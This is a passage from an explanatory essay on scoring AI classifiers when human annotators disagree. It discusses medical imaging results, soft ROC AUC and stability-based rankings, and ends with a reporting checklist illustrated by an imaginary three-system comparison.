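The results for support devices fit the argument. The model matched the radiologists on disputed images and was far behind on clear ones, although the overall gap was already noticeable. The results for lung opacity do not fit, because the gap was about as large on clear images as on the most disputed ones. Enlarged hearts look like the best evidence, with an F1 gap of .02 overall and .35 on unanimous images, but only about 6 of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so the .35 depends on a handful of patients. The accuracy gap was .07 on the unanimous images and .06 overall.

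In a further test on about 200,000 mammograms, the AI system's F1 was lower than the "human" F1 by .09 where the doctors had disagreed and by .89 where they had agreed. This comparison is weaker evidence because Elangovan and colleagues had no independent doctor to score. They drew the "human" answers from the labels that formed the reference, so those answers were always perfect when the doctors agreed.

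They suspect that scores based on vote shares have the same problem. On the delivery comment, vote share puts the average annotator (.31) close to the random guesser (.25). Credit by distance separates them better (.74 against .55), because the annotators disagree only about which negative emotion fits best, while the guesser answers "joy" a quarter of the time. This is only one comment, but it suggests that partial credit can reveal some of the differences that disagreement hides when the disputed labels are close in meaning.

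Splitting results by how much people agree requires several labels per input, and a system's stated confidence can't replace them. In the dermatology comparison by Dolphin and Knowles, the correlation between a model's confidence in its first diagnosis and the dermatologists' confidence in theirs was only .05 to .18. The models' stated confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both easy and hard cases.

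### When the choice of score changes the winner

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, compared ordinary scores with versions that use vote shares. An X-ray that two of three radiologists call positive counts as two-thirds positive and one-third negative. If pᵢ is the positive share for image i, the soft version of ROC AUC is

Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (Σ pᵢ × Σ (1 − pᵢ))

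where the top sum runs over all pairs in which the system ranks image j above image i. With yes/no labels this equals the ordinary score.

They took four image-recognition networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and compared them on 13 tasks. Three tasks concerned features of skin lesions, and ten concerned findings on chest X-rays from two collections, CheXpert and VinDr. The best network changed on 4 of the 13 tasks under ROC AUC and on 5 under average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking. In all four changes under ROC AUC, a network called VGG-16 took first place:

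| Task | Ordinary: former winner | Ordinary: VGG-16 | Soft: former winner | Soft: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of skin lesions | .709 | .694 | .558 | .560 |
| Collapsed lung (VinDr) | .958 | .928 | .903 | .924 |
| Enlarged heart (CheXpert) | .752 | .717 | .683 | .694 |
| Partly collapsed lung (CheXpert) | .765 | .742 | .729 | .735 |

The leads are small, and Lionetti and colleagues give no intervals for them. They also overstate the changes on VinDr. They list three findings as examples of a new winner, but VGG-16 already led on two of them under the ordinary scores.

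The same pattern appeared among ten systems from the CheXpert public ranking. Ranking by soft ROC AUC changed the leader on two of five findings. For enlarged hearts, the first system fell to sixth and the fourth rose to first, but only .018 separated first from tenth under the ordinary score. The choice between a hard and a soft score therefore matters most when the systems are close, which is also when an evaluator most wants to use the score to choose between them.

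Soft scores may give more stable rankings of classifiers. Lionetti and colleagues redrew the annotators' votes 1,000 times and checked how much the networks' ranking changed. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than the ordinary version on 8 of 9 tasks, and soft ROC AUC did so on 3 of 9.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, make stability the main goal. Their method estimates how strict and how reliable each annotator is, uses this to compute the probability that an output is wrong, partly right or right, and awards the expected credit. They tested how stable the ranking of systems stayed when they removed some annotators. On a set of chatbot answers where the annotators were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, their ranking was more stable than the majority-vote ranking. On two sets with more agreement, every method gave the same stable ranking,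 though each set had only two systems to rank. On a small set of medical summaries, their method was slightly less stable than majority voting.

Stability is worth reporting, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one assumes one true answer, so it could treat the three people who chose anger for the delivery comment as unreliable.

### What to report

Even on a single comment, the choice of score can make either A or B win. A report should therefore contain:

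1. **The rules, and when the evaluator fixed them.** They include the list of labels, the question to annotators, the cut-offs and the main score. An evaluator who picks the score after seeing the results can choose the winner.
2. **A hard score beside the partial-credit score.** Readers need both figures to see how much of a result, such as B's .78 on the delivery comment, comes from partial credit.
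3. **The weights and their source.** If the company sets the distance between annoyance and anger to 0, for example, A and B tie.
4. **The human yardstick and the score of a random guess,** both calculated with the same rules as the systems' scores.
5. **Results by level of disagreement,** with the number of inputs in each group and the number of annotators per input.
6. **A separate count of gross errors.** An average credit can hide them, as in the scores for musical keys.
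7. **Intervals.** Resampling the inputs many times gives an interval for the difference between two systems. Resampling the annotators shows whether the reference labels are firm. If ten new annotators came from a population with the delivery comment's vote shares, anger would beat annoyance 18% of the time, and A and B would then swap their accuracy scores.

Suppose that the company follows this list on 1,000 comments. At least eight of the ten annotators agree on 700 of them, and the other 300 are contested. A gross error is "joy" for a complaint or a negative emotion for a happy comment. The figures are imaginary:

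| | A | B | C | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all comments | .85 | .82 | .51 | .78 |
| Accuracy, 700 clear comments | .92 | .95 | .60 | .90 |
| Accuracy, 300 contested comments | .70 | .50 | .30 | .50 |
| Credit by distance | .92 | .94 | .68 | .91 |
| Gross errors | 30 | 8 | 210 | 20 |

C is worse than a person on every line. A has the highest accuracy, 3.9 points above B before rounding. If exactly one of the two is right on 200 of the comments, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But B is ahead on clear comments, and A's lead comes entirely from contested ones, where half of the annotators would also miss the majority label.

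B also makes 8 gross errors, while A makes 30. If no comment caused a gross error in both systems, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. A company that mainly wants to avoid thanking people for their complaints should choose B, although A has the higher accuracy.
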